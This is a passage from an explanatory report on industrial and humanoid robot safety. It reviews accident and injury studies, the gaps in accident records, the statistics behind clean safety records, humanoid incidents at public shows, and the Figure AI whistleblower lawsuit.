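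Raised speeds are easier to catch. Many robot controllers display a code that changes when someone edits the safety settings, so a supervisor can compare it each week with the code recorded at approval. The code doesn't change if someone makes the program faster but keeps it below the safety-rated speed limit. An integrator can allow for such increases by measuring contact forces at that limit instead of at the programmed speed.

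Accident investigators in Washington State recommend training operators to watch continually for hazards and redefine the risk zone, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*. That makes sense in the bracket cell, where the worker will probably notice before the integrator does that the brackets have started to jam.

### What the accident studies found

In *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", and confirmed 41 robot-related deaths. In 32 of them, the description mentioned direct contact with a robot moving under its own power. Most of the deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial robots.

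*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) examines nonfatal injuries using the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA. It concludes that workplaces need guards and collision avoidance systems that detect individual extremities, and that measures that take effect after contact should focus on preventing finger amputations. In the bracket cell, a floor scanner that detects the worker's legs would not detect her fingers between the gripper's jaws.

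*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of injuries. About 85% of the claims involved only medical care, with no more than seven days off work. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58% of the claims. Another 21% came from overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts. Limiting the robot's speed or force would not prevent these overexertion injuries.

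*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted between 27 and 49 accidents a year in South Korea, nearly all in manufacturing. MSC Direct, an industrial supplier that summarises the study, reports that over half trapped a worker under or between parts of the robot and a third were collisions.

| Study | Records | Cases | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 34 with stationary robots, 7 with mobile ones |
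| Sanders and colleagues | Severe injuries reported to OSHA, 2015–2022 | 77 accidents | 54 with stationary robots (66 injuries), 23 with mobile ones (27 injuries) |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio compensation claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 937 with fixed robots, 64 with mobile ones, 75 unknown |
| *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* | Korean operator accidents, 2009–2019 | 369 accidents | 355 in manufacturing, 14 in services and construction |

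### Maintenance, normal operation and shared space

At least 24 of the 41 deaths in Layne's study happened during maintenance. The descriptions named the task in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those 17 it was unjamming the machine, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Some of the other 17 deaths may also have happened during maintenance rather than normal operation, because some descriptions were too short to mention it. Better descriptions in the later records may also explain why maintenance appears in 73% of the deaths from 2005 onwards but only 42% of the earlier ones.

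Freeing a stuck bracket is the kind of short, irregular job that appears in the fatal cases, but a worker who does it several times a week may not think of it as maintenance. Layne recommends shutting off the power completely and locking it off so that nobody can restart the robot while someone is inside the cell. An integrator can make workers more likely to do this by putting the switch within reach of the bench and choosing a tray that rarely jams.

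It is not known how many of the injured people were working beside a robot that used power and force limiting (PFL) or speed and separation monitoring (SSM). Suresh and colleagues note that earlier US studies, including those by Layne and Sanders, did not examine robot types and operating conditions in detail. The Korean figures group accidents by industry and type of accident, and Europe seems to have no record that separates collaborative applications from fenced cells. A Finnish team published a study of robot accidents in 2010, but that was six years before ISO/TS 15066 introduced contact limits for each part of the body.

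The Ohio study labels 76% of the claims "collaborative", but this can't be the share of injuries caused by robots running under PFL or SSM. Reviewers chose the label from descriptions of one to three sentences, and applied it to work such as assembly, material handling and welding. The claims also begin in 2001, five years before ISO 10218 first defined collaborative operation. In 590 of the 1,076 claims, it was unclear even whether the robot had a cage. Of the rest, 336 involved a robot without a cage and 150 a caged one.

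### What the records leave out

Even deaths can be missing from accident records. In 1985, federal investigators described the 1984 death as the first documented robot-related fatality in the United States, based on the information they had. Layne dates the first to 1979, when a robot arm that retrieved parts struck and killed a worker at a car plant. Layne thinks his own count is probably too low, because his search found only cases whose descriptions included one of his keywords.

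OSHA's severe injury reports cover only amputations, the loss of an eye and hospital admissions, and only in 32 of 54 states and territories, according to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*. A gripper could bruise a worker's hand every week without producing a report. Compensation claims do include bruises, which account for a fifth of the diagnoses in Ohio, but Suresh and colleagues note that some workers don't file claims because they fear retaliation or losing work time. Most very large employers are also missing from the claims data because they tend to insure themselves.

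A bigger problem is that nobody has counted the hours people spend near robots. Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have contributed. That is plausible, but without reliable employee numbers they couldn't calculate injury rates. Claims would also fall if fewer people worked near robots, or if more employers left the state insurance scheme.

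Better accident report forms would fix some of this. CDC suggests a standard way to classify robot-related injuries, and Suresh and colleagues propose recording the robot's model number. For shared workspaces, a form should also record the protective method and whether it was active at the time, since a model number doesn't show how an integrator set up the cell.

### Why a clean record proves little

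A factory with no injuries may be safe, or its robots may not have run long enough for one to occur. Suppose a firm has 20 bracket cells and a person works beside each for 2,000 hours a year. That makes 200,000 hours in five years.

| True rate of serious injuries | Expected injuries in five years | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per million hours | 0.2 | 82% |
| 5 per million hours | 1 | 37% |
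| 10 per million hours | 2 | 14% |

Even if the cells injured people at ten times the firm's target rate, the firm would have about a one in seven chance of recording no injuries in five years. With no injuries in 200,000 hours, the firm can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 15 per million hours. Showing that it is below one per million hours would take 75 years without an injury.

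The firm can learn faster by counting more frequent events, such as contacts between arms and people. If each arm touches someone once a day, the firm will record about 5,000 contacts across its 20 cells in 250 working days. Chance would usually change that total by less than 150, so a 10% rise would be easy to see. More contacts don't always mean more injuries, but they are a good reason to visit the cells and measure the forces again.

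### Humanoids in public

Humanoid makers say they don't know of any case in which one of their robots seriously hurt or killed someone, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. This is weak evidence of safety because few humanoids work close to people yet. For example, Mint reports that robots made by Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory.

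The best-documented incidents of 2026 happened at public shows. In June, NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) reported that a Unitree G1 kicked a boy in the stomach at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang. A video shows the kick, and local media reported that he was not seriously hurt. His mother complained that staff were slow to react. A month earlier, a robot at a school sports day in the same region tripped, fell and started kicking towards the performers around it.

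Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, adds that a G1 injured a child with its arm during a dance in Shanxi province in March. Lim puts the robot's kicking force at about 100 newtons, apparently as a general figure rather than a measurement of this kick. That is less than half the 220 newtons ISO/TS 15066 allows for a brief blow to the abdomen, yet the boy doubled over in pain. The actual force may have been higher. The limit is also meant for working adults and was never tested on children.

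These incidents are weak evidence of whether the bounds work in factories, because ISO 10218 doesn't apply to public shows. They do show that a robot performing fast, programmed movements is dangerous when nothing stops it as someone comes close. A barrier that kept the audience beyond the robot's reach would probably have prevented the kick.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

The most detailed claims about a humanoid's impact forces come from a lawsuit. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the US robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him for raising safety concerns. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are falsehoods, which it will discredit in court. Gruendel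 is asking for damages and a jury trial, according to Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*

Only the filing of the suit and Gruendel's dismissal are established, and the rest of his account is alleged. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports his claim that he ran impact tests in July 2025 in which the robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with 20 times the force that causes pain. By his calculation, this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also says a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee when it punched a refrigerator, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door.

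The claim about pain is hard to assess without knowing the force in newtons and the part of the body hit. Han and colleagues measured pain thresholds by pressing slowly on volunteers, and 20 times those thresholds would be about 740 newtons on the abdomen and 2,200 on the forehead. If both of Gruendel's comparisons describe the same blow, a skull would also fracture at less than ten times the force that first causes pain. A court would need to see his measurements, the device and the thresholds he used. But if the forces were anywhere near these values, people should not have been within the robot's reach while it could move at that speed.

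Gruendel also alleges that Figure largely abandoned a project to add an emergency stop to protect employees, and that it had no formal system for reporting incidents when he arrived. If it had no such system, a near miss like the one at the refrigerator could easily have gone unrecorded. That near miss injured nobody, so it would not have appeared in OSHA's severe injury reports or in compensation claims either.
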